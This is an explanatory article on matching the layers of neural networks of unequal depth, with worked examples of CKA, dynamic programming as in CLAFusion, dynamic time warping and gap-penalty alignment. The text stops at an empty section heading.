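# Aligning the layers of neural networks of different depth by dynamic programming and optimal transport

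## The problem of matching layers between networks of unequal depth

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which transforms the numbers produced by the layer before it. The first layer takes an input, such as an image or a sentence, and the last produces a prediction. The number of layers is the network's depth, which varies even among networks that do the same job. For example, the language model Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, while Mistral-7B has 32. A layer alignment records which layer of one network does roughly the same work as which layer or layers of another.

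Some researchers align layers to find out whether separately trained networks go through the same intermediate steps. Others do it for practical purposes, such as merging the weights of two trained networks into one. *On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method called CLAFusion for this kind of merging.

When two networks have the same design, matching layers by number, such as layer 7 with layer 7, is a reasonable first guess. When their depths differ, this guess goes wrong almost immediately. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of VGG11 and VGG13, two image classifiers from one family. The second convolutional layer of VGG11 has 128 channels and works on a 112 by 112 image, while that of VGG13 has 64 channels and works on a 224 by 224 image. A one-to-one pairing also cannot cover every layer when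 the counts differ. *Training-free Heterogeneous Model Merging* (2025) gets around this by dividing the deeper network into segments of similar layers.

### Comparing one layer with another

Any data-based alignment starts with a way to compare two layers. A layer's activation matrix contains the outputs of its neurons on a set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron.

Only the rows correspond between two networks, and only if both networks received the same inputs in the same order. The columns are not much help in a comparison, because one layer may have 64 neurons and the other 2,048, and even at equal widths the fifth neuron of one network has no special relation to the fifth neuron of another. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, explicitly require that the inputs and their order match.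 They also hold fixed the rule that turns a layer's raw output into a row, for instance by keeping one token of a text or pooling over the positions in an image.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common score for comparing two activation matrices. Each layer represents some inputs as similar and others as different, and CKA measures how similar this pattern is in the two layers, without pairing up their neurons.

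Let X and Y be the two activation matrices. First centre them: from each neuron's column, subtract that neuron's average over the inputs. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Each entry of YᵀX is a dot product, taken over the inputs, between a neuron of one layer and a neuron of the other. The numerator therefore adds up the squared covariances between the two layers, apart from a constant factor. The same number results from multiplying XXᵀ and YYᵀ entry by entry and summing, and those two matrices hold the similarities between inputs, so the formula does measure the shared pattern. The denominator puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1.

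A small example shows how CKA is calculated for two layers given the same three inputs. One layer has a single neuron, with outputs 1, 2, 3. The other has two neurons, with outputs 2, 4, 6 and 3, 0, 3. Centring turns these outputs into (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (1, −2, 1). The dot products between the layers are 4 and 0, so the numerator is 4² + 0² = 16. The denominator is 2 × √(8² + 6²) = 20, and CKA is 0.80. The neuron with outputs 2, 4, 6 doubles the outputs of the single neuron and would score 1 by itself. The other neuron lowers the score because its outputs are uncorrelated with those of the single neuron.

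Swapping the first two rows of Y, as if the second network had received the inputs in a different order, lowers CKA to 0.65, even though neither network has changed.

The direction of centring also affects the score. The formula that Nguyen and colleagues print for CLAFusion subtracts averages over neurons instead of over inputs. In the small case, this would turn the one-neuron layer into zeros and leave the score undefined.

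Rotating either layer's activations as a whole, or multiplying them all by one positive constant, does not change CKA. Neither does renumbering the neurons, whose order is arbitrary. One can therefore match layers before matching any neurons, and *Training-free Heterogeneous Model Merging* relies on this. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score. Kornblith and colleagues intended this, because they proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear map cannot tell layers apart once their activations have as many independent dimensions as there are inputs.

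Their main test used ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier, each trained from a different random start. For each layer, they picked the most similar layer in another copy and checked whether it was in the same position. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for five scores based on canonical correlation, an older family of methods. This is a strong result, but the test requires a known correct match for each layer, which networks of unequal depth don't have. For classifiers of different depths, they could only inspect the scores, which suggested that the extra layers of a deeper network fall in between the layers of the shallower one. CKA also has weaknesses, which affect any alignment computed from it.

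### The similarity matrix

A similarity matrix has one row per layer of one network and one column per layer of the other. Each entry measures how similar the two layers' activations are when both networks run on the same inputs. *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) computes these similarities with linear CKA. It counts the input as layer zero and does not count the final output scores as a layer.

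Comparing every pair of layers can take a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues compared 27 points in ResNet56, an image classifier, with nine points in the shallower ResNet20, for a total of 243 pairs. They also trained a separate network to predict the similarity scores from the weights alone. They report that it compares a pair about 37 times faster, but training it requires a collection of networks whose true scores have already been computed from their activations.

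Some algorithms minimize total cost instead of maximizing total similarity. They use a cost matrix, which replaces each similarity in the table with a dissimilarity, usually 1 minus the similarity. CLAFusion uses 1 minus linear CKA.

Take a shallow network B with three layers and a deep network A with five. The scores are invented.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B1** | .90 | .70 | .30 | .20 | .10 |
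| **B2** | .60 | .85 | .50 | .45 | .40 |
| **B3** | .20 | .50 | .75 | .80 | .78 |

In the matching cost matrix, B1 with A1 costs .10 and B1 with A5 costs .90.

The high scores run from the top left to the bottom right, as they tend to in real networks. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, built such a matrix for every pair of models in a set of 24 language models. They scored each pair of layers by shared nearest neighbours rather than by CKA. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model, found each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer, and took the average share of those ten that the two layers had in common. In every pair of models, the average similarity was higher in a band around the diagonal than outside it.

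The last row of the example has three almost equal scores, which is also realistic. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) computed CKA between every pair of layers within individual image classifiers. In very deep or very wide networks, they found long runs of consecutive layers with nearly the same activations. If A3, A4 and A5 form such a run, naming one of them as the best partner for B3 means little.

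### Matching by relative depth

The simplest rule does not use the matrix at all. It pairs layers that sit at the same fraction of their networks' depths. Layer i of a network with n layers goes to layer

1 + (i − 1)(m − 1)/(n − 1)

of a network with m layers, rounded to the nearest whole number. First layers go together, last layers go together, and the rest spread out evenly. In the example B1 goes to A1, B2 to A3 and B3 to A5, for a total similarity of .90 + .50 + .78 = 2.18.

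Rules of this kind are common. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) say in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* that most earlier work on transferring activations between language models uses fixed layers at roughly equal relative depth. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), for example, fits a linear map from one model's activations to another's and picks the two layers by relative depth because layers at different relative depths behave differently. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) uses the rounded formula above to choose a fixed number of layers from a single language model.

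The details vary. Sudakov and colleagues describe a version that multiplies the layer number by the ratio of the two depths and rounds down. Counting layers from one gives A1, A3 and A5 again, while counting from zero, as programmers usually do, gives A1, A2 and A4. They also test a "terminal" rule, which lines up the last layers and works backwards. That would match B's three layers to A3, A4 and A5, for a total of only 1.53.

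The problem with all these rules is that they use only the two layer counts. Any three-layer network and any five-layer network therefore get the same alignment, whether or not they have been trained. In the example, B2 is matched to A3, which scores .50, even though the adjacent layer A2 scores .85.

Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B may be a real example of proportional depth matching the wrong layers. The formula matches layer 10 of Mistral's 32 to layer 24 of Llama's 80. But Wolfram and Schein describe the early layers of this pair as corresponding almost one-to-one, with the compression in the middle, which would put the match much nearer to Llama's layer 10. They also say that the most similar layers never stray far from proportional depth in any pair they studied. These two statements are slightly at odds, so the rule is probably a decent approximation that is noticeably off in places.

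Matching layers by relative depth is hard to beat. Sudakov and colleagues learned maps between the activations of seven language models and tested whether the true activation was the nearest neighbour of the mapped one. For models of comparable size, the success rate was 0.727 when layers were matched by relative depth and 0.544 when they were weighted by their CKA scores. A method that uses the data can therefore do worse than one that doesn't. However, the CKA baseline spreads each layer's weight over the other network's layers, one layer at a time, without looking for a good overall match, so this result is weak evidence about algorithms that do look for one.

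### Matching each layer to its most similar partner

Greedy matching uses the matrix to pair each layer of one network with the most similar layer of the other, without regard to the other matches. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) describes this as the standard approach to comparing networks, whichever similarity score is used.

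Starting from B, greedy matching gives A1, A2 and A4, for a total of 2.55, compared with 2.18 for matching by relative depth. No other choice of one partner per B layer can give a higher total, because each B layer already has its highest-scoring partner.

Starting from A gives a different alignment: B1, B2, B3, B3, B3. Here A3 is matched to B3, which appears three times, whereas starting from B matches B3 to A4 and leaves A3 and A5 unused. Shah and Khosla report this behaviour in real comparisons, where greedy matching often left many layers without a partner and assigned most of the matches to one or a few layers.

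Greedy matching happens to preserve the order of the layers in this example, but it does not always do so. If the score of B2 with A5 were .86 instead of .40 and all other scores stayed the same, greedy matching starting from B would match B2 to A5 and B3 to A4, so the later layer of B would have the earlier partner in A. An alignment without such reversals is called order-preserving, or monotone.

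A crossing like that is merely odd for some purposes but makes the matching unusable for others. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) joins trained networks with "stitches", connections that carry activations from a layer of one network into the other, and its matching procedure must not create cycles. With the crossed matches, a signal could leave A at A5, enter B at B2, move on to B3, cross back to A4 and arrive at A5 again, so neither network could finish its computation.

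### What an algorithm has to decide

Instead of using either rule, an algorithm can search the whole matrix for the alignment with the best total. The result then depends on which alignments are allowed, and the algorithms differ in three choices.

One choice is whether the matching must preserve the order of the layers. Feed-forward networks run their layers in sequence, which is a good reason to require it. But the requirement would then be partly responsible for any diagonal pattern in the result, whereas a diagonal found without it is a finding about the networks.

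Another question is whether a layer may have several partners. B3 resembles A3, A4 and A5 about equally, so if each layer can have only one partner, the choice among them rests on a margin of .02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues for comparing a layer of one network with a window of neighbouring layers in the other, because matching features often appear at nearby but not identical depths.

An alignment method can also either leave some layers unmatched or require every layer to be matched. Matching B's layers to A1, A2 and A4 leaves A3 and A5 unmatched. This does no harm if one only wants the closest counterpart of each B layer, but anyone merging the two networks has to do something with A3 and A5. Requiring every layer to be matched avoids this problem but forces matches on layers that may have no real counterpart.

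## One-to-one order-preserving matching by dynamic programming

One way to search the matrix is to match each layer of the shallower network to a different layer of the deeper network, in order, leaving some of the deeper network's layers unmatched. CLAFusion starts from such an alignment. *Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks via Cross-Layer Alignment* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), the CLAFusion paper under another title, calls finding this alignment the cross-layer alignment problem.

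### The cross-layer alignment problem

Let A be the deeper network, with m hidden layers, and B the shallower one, with n. (Hidden layers are those between the input and the output.) Write C(j, i) for the cost of matching layer j of A with layer i of B, and a(i) for the partner that layer i of B receives. The problem is to choose the partners so that the sum

C(a(1), 1) + C(a(2), 2) + … + C(a(n), n)

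is as small as possible, subject to three conditions:

- a(1) < a(2) < … < a(n)
- a(1) = 1
- a(n) = m

The first condition makes the alignment strictly increasing, so matches cannot cross and no two layers of B can share a partner. The other two conditions are anchors that match the first layers to each other and the last layers to each other, whatever the costs. Nguyen and colleagues justify the anchors by the large influence that the first and last hidden layers usually have on a network's performance. They leave the input and output layers out of the search because these are the same in both networks.

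There are usually far too many alignments to try one by one. With both anchors fixed, the algorithm chooses n − 2 partners from the m − 2 layers between them. This gives three possible alignments for the three-layer and five-layer networks of the running example, and about 3.4 × 10²¹ for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, which have 32 and 80 layers.

### Filling in the table

Dynamic programming avoids this enumeration by solving small versions of the problem first and reusing the answers. Let S(i, j) be the lowest cost of matching the first i layers of B using only the first j layers of A. There are two possibilities for layer j of A. If it stays unmatched, the cost is the same as without it, S(i, j − 1). If it has a partner, the cheapest arrangement makes that partner layer i of B, since the order condition lets no earlier layer of B take A's layer j while layer i still needs a later one. The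 cost is then S(i − 1, j − 1) + C(j, i). The smaller of the two is the answer:

S(i, j) = min{ S(i, j − 1), S(i − 1, j − 1) + C(j, i) }

Cells with j smaller than i have no valid matching, because i layers of B cannot each have a different partner among fewer than i layers of A. The algorithm treats the cost of these cells as infinite.

In the running example, the costs are 1 minus the similarities:

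| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B1** | .10 | .30 | .70 | .80 | .90 |
| **B2** | .40 | .15 | .50 | .55 | .60 |
| **B3** | .80 | .50 | .25 | .20 | .22 |

The first anchor fixes the top row of S. B1 must go to A1, at a cost of .10, so every cell in that row is .10. The recurrence fills in the rest:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B1** | .10 | .10 | .10 | .10 | .10 |
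| **B2** | – | .25 | .25 | .25 | .25 |
| **B3** | – | – | .50 | .45 | .45 |

For instance, at the cell for B2 and A3, the algorithm compares .25, the cost of leaving A3 unmatched, with .10 + .50 = .60, the cost of matching A3 to B2.

The bottom right cell, .45, is the lowest cost with only the first anchor. It comes from the alignment (1, 2, 4), which matches B1, B2 and B3 to A1, A2 and A4. To respect the last anchor as well, the algorithm must match B3 to A5 and add the cost of that match to the lowest cost for the layers before them, which gives .25 + .22 = .47.

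The table holds only costs, so a second pass, called backtracking, recovers the alignment. It starts from the match of B3 with A5 and moves to the cell for B2 and A4. That cell has the same value as its left neighbour, so A4 stays unmatched, and A3 stays unmatched for the same reason. At A2 the left neighbour is impossible, so B2 must match A2, and B1 matches A1. The result is (1, 2, 5), with a total similarity of 3 − .47 = 2.53.

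Matching by relative depth gave the alignment (1, 3, 5), with a score of 2.18. Dynamic programming's improvement over this comes entirely from moving B2 from A3 to A2. Greedy matching scored slightly higher than dynamic programming, at 2.55, because it could match B3 to A4 instead of A5. Without the last anchor, dynamic programming would have returned the greedy alignment. With no anchors, it returns the greedy alignment whenever that alignment is strictly increasing, apart from ties.

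Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the method with an even simpler cost, the squared difference between the numbers of neurons in two layers. Their network A has layers of 5, 4, 3 and 1 neurons, and B has layers of 3, 2 and 1:

| | A1 (5) | A2 (4) | A3 (3) | A4 (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B1 (3)** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **B2 (2)** | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **B3 (1)** | 16 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The anchors fix every match except B2's. Matching B2 to A2 would cost 4 and matching it to A3 costs 1, so the best alignment is (1, 3, 4), with a total cost of 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. Without the anchors, (2, 3, 4) would cost 2. The first anchor accounts for more than half of the total cost in this example.

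The algorithm fills in at most one table cell for each pair of layers and does a fixed amount of work in each cell, so its running time is proportional to m × n, written O(mn). For Llama and Mistral, the table has 2,560 cells.

### An error in the printed algorithm

The algorithm printed by Nguyen and colleagues does not quite solve the problem they define, because it fills in the table without the first anchor and sets a(1) = 1 only afterwards. The partners of the later layers may therefore depend on a choice for B1 that this last step overwrites.

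Here is a small case in which this goes wrong. The blank cells can hold any non-negative costs.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B1** | .5 | 0 | | |
| **B2** | | .2 | .3 | |
| **B3** | | | | 0 |

While filling in the table, the algorithm finds that B1 can be matched to A2 at a cost of 0. B2 then has to be matched to A3, which brings the total to .3, lower than the .7 for matching B1 to A1 and B2 to A2. The algorithm then resets B1 to A1 but leaves B2 at A3. The result is (1, 3, 4), which costs .5 + .3 + 0 = .8, while (1, 2, 4) satisfies the same conditions and costs .7.

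The fix is to set every cell of the top row to C(1, 1) before filling in the rest, as in the running example. The first anchor then affects every later decision, and the algorithm returns (1, 2, 4).

The printed version always returns a valid alignment, but the alignment can be suboptimal only when another layer of A resembles B1 more than A1 does. The paper's toy example meets this condition, but the answer there happens to be right because moving B1 to A1 changes the unanchored solution (2, 3, 4) to (1, 3, 4).

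The error probably did not affect the main published experiments either. In one, Nguyen and colleagues removed the first anchor and found the same alignments, so it cannot have mattered when the algorithm applied that anchor. In their experiments with residual networks, the anchors determine the whole alignment anyway.

### Other algorithms for the same problem

Without the order condition and the anchors, this would be an assignment problem. The standard example is giving each of n workers a different one of m jobs at the lowest total cost. The Hungarian algorithm solves such problems. Nguyen and colleagues give its running time here as O(mn²), compared with O(mn) for dynamic programming.

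The ordinary Hungarian algorithm can return crossed matches, which is a better reason than speed to choose dynamic programming. In the variant of the running example where B2 and A5 have a similarity of .86, the best one-to-one assignment matches B1 to A1, B2 to A5 and B3 to A4, for a total of 2.56. The best order-preserving alignment scores 2.53 with anchors and 2.55 without them, so the Hungarian algorithm would reverse two layers for a difference of .01. Speed matters little because, with 32 and 80 layers, mn² is about 82,000, a trivial amount of work compared with running two language models to obtain the similarities.

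The order condition also can't simply be built into the costs, because a crossing involves two pairs of layers and each cost depends on only one. Nguyen and colleagues' description of cross-layer alignment as a special case of the assignment problem is therefore a little misleading.

There is a special case in which the order takes care of itself. Suppose that a single number describes each layer, that these numbers increase with depth in both networks, and that the cost is the squared difference. Take two layers of B with numbers x < x′ and two layers of A with numbers y < y′. Matching them crosswise costs

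2(x′ − x)(y′ − y)

more than matching them in order, so a crossing never pays. The same holds if the numbers decrease with depth in both networks, as the widths do in the toy example.

Apart from the anchors, this special case is a partial optimal transport problem in one dimension. Optimal transport moves weight from one set of points to another at the lowest total cost, and the partial version lets some of the weight stay where it is, as the surplus layers of A do here. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an existing method solves this problem in O(mn) time, but they consider the assumption too strict for general use. Layer widths often stay constant or go up and down, and CKA compares pairs of layers without assigning each layer a number. Dynamic programming does not need the assumption and works with any cost matrix.

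### What the anchors decide in advance

The anchors matter more than they seem to. Nguyen and colleagues trained two simple networks on images of handwritten digits. The deeper network had hidden layers of 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 neurons, and the shallower one had layers of 400, 200 and 100. They computed alignments with three costs. One was based on the number of neurons, and the other two, including 1 minus CKA, were based on the networks' responses.

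Without anchors, all three costs gave (1, 2, 3) in almost every run, though CKA gave (1, 2, 5) for one of the five random seeds. The (1, 2, 3) matching is unsurprising because the first three layers of the deeper network have the same widths as the three layers of the shallower one. With both anchors, all three costs gave (1, 2, 5) every time.

The last anchor therefore moved B3 from the 100-neuron layer, its best match by nearly every measurement, to a 25-neuron layer. This may be reasonable for fusion, where the last hidden layers of both networks feed into the same kind of output. But it improved the fused network's accuracy only slightly, and much less than matching the first layers to each other did. When the goal is to find which layers do the same work, the anchor replaces a measured match with an assumed one.

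The agreement between the three costs is also weak evidence when both anchors are fixed. With three and five layers, only the partner of B2 is then open, and it has three candidates. The agreement without anchors is stronger evidence because there are ten possible alignments.

When two networks have equal depth, the only way to match every layer one-to-one and in order is to pair each layer with the layer of the same number, whatever the similarity matrix. The method therefore cannot detect that two equally deep networks perform the same computations at different depths.

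### Convolutional networks

Many image classifiers consist of convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, followed by fully connected layers, in which each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. Nguyen and colleagues align the two types separately, because they serve different functions and there is no good way to average the weights of one type with those of the other. Joining the two alignments preserves the order of the layers.

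CLAFusion also divides the convolutional layers into groups. In the VGG networks, the groups are separated by pooling layers, which reduce the size of the image. A layer can only be matched to a layer in the corresponding group of the other network, so matched layers work on images of the same size. The fusion step requires the sizes to be equal when it compares neurons by their activations.

Grouping leaves few alignments to choose from. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues aligned the eight convolutional layers of a narrowed VGG11 with the ten of a widened VGG13. The anchors alone would allow 28 alignments. With grouping, the last three groups each have two layers in both networks, so their layers can match in only one way. The first two groups each have one layer in VGG11 and two in VGG13, which leaves four alignments, or two if the networks' first layers must match.

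The two anchors contradict each other inside these groups, because together they would require a single VGG11 layer to match both the first and the last layer of a two-layer group. The published alignment matches the two VGG11 layers to layers 1 and 3 of VGG13, the first layers of their groups, and it was the same for every random seed.

Residual networks, or ResNets, consist of blocks of layers, and each block has a shortcut that carries its input around those layers. A stage is a run of blocks with the same number of channels. In ResNets, Nguyen and colleagues match whole blocks within each stage and compute the cost from the responses of the second convolutional layer in each block.

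ResNet34 has stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, while ResNet18 has two blocks in every stage. In each stage, the anchors match ResNet18's first block to ResNet34's first block and ResNet18's second block to ResNet34's last. If ResNet34's blocks are numbered from the start of the network, the alignment is (1, 3, 4, 7, 8, 13, 14, 16).

Only one alignment is possible, so any cost matrix would produce it, including one filled with random numbers. Matching by relative depth within each stage would also produce it. Matching by relative depth over the whole network gives (1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 12, 14, 16), which agrees on five of the eight blocks. The ResNet results are among the paper's main evidence for CLAFusion, but they cannot show that measuring similarity between layers helps, because the similarities had no influence on the alignment.

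### Ties

Several alignments can share the lowest cost. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and keep whichever one backtracking finds, which depends on how the program breaks ties. When matching a layer of A and leaving it unmatched have equal cost, a program that leaves it unmatched will pair the layer of B with an earlier layer of A than a program that matches it would.

This is harmless when ties are rare, as they are with CKA scores computed to many decimal places, but it can be serious with costs based on the number of neurons. All layers in Llama-3.1-70B have the same width, as do all layers in Mistral-7B, so every pair of layers has the same cost and all 3.4 × 10²¹ anchored alignments tie. The alignment a program returns is then meaningless. One program would match almost all of Mistral's layers to the earliest layers of Llama, and another would match them to the latest.

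Near-ties, like the one between A4 and A5 as partners for B3, are the more common problem with CKA. A different sample of inputs could easily change which layer is matched. Nguyen and colleagues used 200 inputs to compute the costs in their experiments with VGG and ResNet networks. The algorithm returns a single alignment without showing how close the alternatives were, so it makes sense to also compute the cost of the second-best alignment or to repeat the alignment with other inputs.

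### More than two networks

Aligning several networks jointly is much harder, because each cost then applies to a set of layers, one from each network. Nguyen and colleagues leave this problem for future work. They instead take the deepest network as a first estimate of the fused network and align each of the others to it. They then give all the networks equal depth and fuse them with OTFusion, an earlier method that matches the neurons of corresponding layers by optimal transport.

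This reduces the problem to a series of two-network alignments, but it never aligns two shallower networks directly with each other. Suppose that B and another three-layer network, D, are both aligned to the five-layer network A, with B at (1, 2, 5) and D at (1, 4, 5). The middle layer of B corresponds to A2 and that of D to A4, so the two middle layers do not correspond to each other. A direct alignment of B and D would have matched them, because two three-layer networks can only be matched layer by layer in order. The result for any two networks therefore depends on which third network serves as the reference.

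### Related methods

Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier method, NeuralMerger, which combined image classifiers such as VGG-16 and LeNet using layer matches its designers chose by hand for those particular networks. They also compare their own alignment with the "longest chain" that Wang and colleagues used to match layers in heterogeneous model transfer, a method for copying weights between networks of different designs. Replacing the longest chain with Nguyen and colleagues' alignment greatly improved accuracy right after the transfer, but the improvement was small after further training.

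*Auto-Keras* (2018) matches layers to measure how far apart two network designs are. It always matches the network with fewer layers to the one with more, so the distance does not depend on which network comes first. The paper offers a proof that this distance is a metric, which means, among other things, that going from one design to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

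Czyzewski, Nowak and Piechowiak (2022), in *Breaking the Architecture Barrier*, use dynamic programming to copy weights from a trained image classifier into a new one with a different design. Their method, DPIAT, compares the shapes of the layers' weight tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold the weights) without running either network. Layers of different types score 0. For layers of the same type, the score is the product, over all dimensions, of the smaller size divided by the larger. Two convolutional layers that differ only in having 64 and 128 output channels therefore score 0.5.

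Czyzewski and colleagues considered matching layers on shape alone but rejected it because it would lose their order. They cite earlier research showing that layers at different depths have different functions and are not interchangeable. Their algorithm, DPIAT, is based on the one for the longest common subsequence, which finds the longest series of symbols that appears in the same order in two strings, with gaps allowed. DPIAT maximizes the sum of the similarity scores instead of the number of shared symbols. It first aligns the layers inside every possible pair of blocks, which gives each pair a score, and then uses those scores to align the blocks.

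DPIAT uses no anchors and may leave layers of either network unmatched. It also allows one layer of the trained network to supply weights to several layers of the new one. To penalize this reuse, the algorithm divides the sum of the scores by √d when one layer supplies d layers. Czyzewski and colleagues give an example with two trained blocks and three new ones, where every possible match has the same score s. Without the penalty, using one trained block three times would score 3s, the same as using both. With the penalty, using one block three times scores about 1.73s, while using one twice and the other once scores about 2.41s. They chose the square root arbitrarily from a family of functions with the same effect. Allowing reuse raises the matching time to O(n²m), where n is here the number of layers in the new network and m the number in the trained one.

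Czyzewski and colleagues report that DPIAT improved accuracy on ImageNet by an average factor of 1.6 after 50 epochs, compared with starting from random weights or from weights predicted by another network. This is good evidence for reusing trained weights, but it does not show how much the matching contributed, since even a mediocre alignment might beat starting from scratch.

Shape is also of little help in matching layers when a network repeats the same layer many times. If every pair of layers has the same score s and the new network is deeper, the alignment depends only on the square-root penalty, which favours using every trained layer about equally often. With two trained layers and four new ones, using each trained layer twice gives a total of 2.83s, compared with 2.73s for using one three times and the other once. The algorithm therefore spreads the trained layers evenly over the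 new network, much as matching by relative depth would.

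## Warping paths and gap penalties: letting one layer match several

One-to-one matching leaves two of A's five layers without a partner, even though A3, A4 and A5 resemble B3 about equally. Dynamic time warping (DTW) can match B3 to all three. Engineers developed it to compare speech recordings in which the same word may be spoken at different speeds, and applying it to neural networks means replacing time with depth.

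### Dynamic time warping

DTW finds the warping path through the cost matrix that has the smallest sum of entries. The path starts at the cell for the first layers of both networks and ends at the cell for their last layers. From any cell it can move one layer forward in both networks (a diagonal move), one layer forward in A only, or one layer forward in B only. A move in only one network matches the other network's current layer to one more layer. No move skips a layer, so the path visits every layer of both networks.

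Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of a path from the start to the cell for layer i of B and layer j of A. The path must have entered that cell from one of three neighbours, so

D(i, j) = C(j, i) + min{ D(i − 1, j − 1), D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1) }

The running example gives this table:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B1** | .10 | .40 | 1.10 | 1.90 | 2.80 |
| **B2** | .50 | .25 | .75 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
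| **B3** | 1.30 | .75 | .50 | .70 | .92 |

Backtracking from the bottom-right cell gives the path B1–A1, B2–A2, B3–A3, B3–A4, B3–A5, with a cost of 0.92. The running time is still proportional to m × n, as for one-to-one matching, although there are now 41 possible paths instead of three alignments.

DTW assigns all of A's extra depth to B3, whereas matching by relative depth would spread it evenly. The near-tie between A3, A4 and A5 no longer matters, because DTW can match all three to B3. The next-best path, which matches A3 to B2 instead of B3, has a cost of 1.17, so the margin is not tiny. But the path shows only that A3, A4 and A5 resemble B3 more than they resemble B2, not that each performs a third of B3's computation.

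A warping path includes both anchors by definition, but they are less harmful here than in one-to-one matching. The anchor that forces B3 to match A5 ruled out its best match, A4, in one-to-one matching, whereas a warping path can match B3 to both.

DTW can also find differences between networks of equal depth, for which strict one-to-one matching has only one possible answer. Take two three-layer networks, P and Q, with these costs:

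| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P1** | .10 | .15 | .70 |
| **P2** | .60 | .50 | .10 |
| **P3** | .80 | .70 | .12 |

Matching layers by number gives a total of .10 + .50 + .12 = .72. The path P1–Q1, P1–Q2, P2–Q3, P3–Q3 has a lower total, .47, even though it has one more cell. This path suggests that Q uses its first two layers to do what P does in its first, and its third layer to do what P does in its second and third.

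The drawback is that every layer must be matched. Suppose that A5 did something B never does, so that its similarity to B3 was .10 instead of .78. The best path would still match the two layers, and its cost would rise from .92 to 1.60. The alignment itself would not show that this match was worse than the others.

### Leaving layers out at a price

Biologists have a similar problem when they compare proteins, because one protein may have gained or lost amino acids since the two diverged from a common ancestor. They often use the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which can leave an element unmatched but applies a fixed gap penalty each time. *Parallel Needleman-Wunsch on CUDA to measure word similarity based on phonetic transcriptions* (2025) applies the same algorithm to the sounds of words.

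*A Customized Memory-aware Architecture for Biological Sequence Alignment* (2025) illustrates gap penalties with the words SEND and AND, scoring +1 for two equal letters, −1 for two different ones and −2 for a gap. SEND has one more letter than AND, so the alignment needs at least one gap. The best total is −1, which comes from matching N and D, pairing A with either S or E, and placing the remaining letter opposite a gap.

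For layers and costs, with a price g for each unmatched layer, the recurrence is

N(i, j) = min{ N(i − 1, j − 1) + C(j, i), N(i − 1, j) + g, N(i, j − 1) + g }

Alignment with gap penalties looks like DTW, except that a non-diagonal move leaves a layer unmatched, so the algorithm adds the gap penalty g instead of the cell's cost.

The gap penalty g limits how dissimilar two matched layers may be. Dropping a match saves its cost but creates two gaps, so the best alignment contains no match that costs more than 2g. In the running example, a g of .15 gives the alignment (1, 2, 4), as one-to-one matching without anchors does. Lowering g to .09 leaves B3 unmatched too, since its match with A4 costs .20 and two gaps cost .18. No value of g is obviously right, because CKA has no natural threshold above which two layers count as performing the same function.

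*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a gap penalty to align the layers of language models. The goal is to detect whether a developer has built a model from someone else's, possibly after deleting or adding layers. The method compares weights, so it needs no inputs. For each layer, it computes the singular values of two products of the layer's attention weight matrices. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. The distance between two layers is the mean squared difference between their rescaled singular values.

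The alignment algorithm POSA matches each layer of the shallower model to a different layer of the deeper one, in order. It applies a penalty ρ for each layer it skips between two matches, but none for layers it skips before the first match or after the last. POSA is therefore closer to one-to-one matching without anchors than to full Needleman–Wunsch, which can leave layers of both networks unmatched.

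Wang and colleagues compared the 32-layer Llama-2-7B with seven models of other depths, five derived from it and two unrelated. They measured how far the average similarity score of the derived models exceeded that of the unrelated ones. With a correlation-based score, the difference was 0.655 for POSA and 0.457 when they sampled the deeper model's layers proportionally. It was 0.322 when they compared only the first layers of both models and 0.474 when they compared only the last.

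This is decent evidence that searching for an alignment can beat matching layers by relative depth. But the test suits POSA, because deleting or inserting layers keeps the original layers in order but not necessarily evenly spaced. Two unrelated models, both from the Qwen family, are also a limited basis for comparison.

The gap penalty seems to contribute nothing. With a score based directly on the distances, derived and unrelated models differed by 0.921 without a penalty, 0.919 with the chosen ρ of 0.002, and 0.807 with a ρ of 0.01. The correlation-based score barely changed between 0 and 0.002. Wang and colleagues describe 0.002 as the best balance, but their results don't support preferring it to zero.

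Another method for tracing the origin of language models needs no alignment. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) divides each model into eight groups of consecutive layers and averages the features within each group, so every model's fingerprint has the same size. This is a coarser form of matching by relative depth. Deleting several layers from one part of a model shifts the group boundaries.

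### H-GRAMA's alignment step

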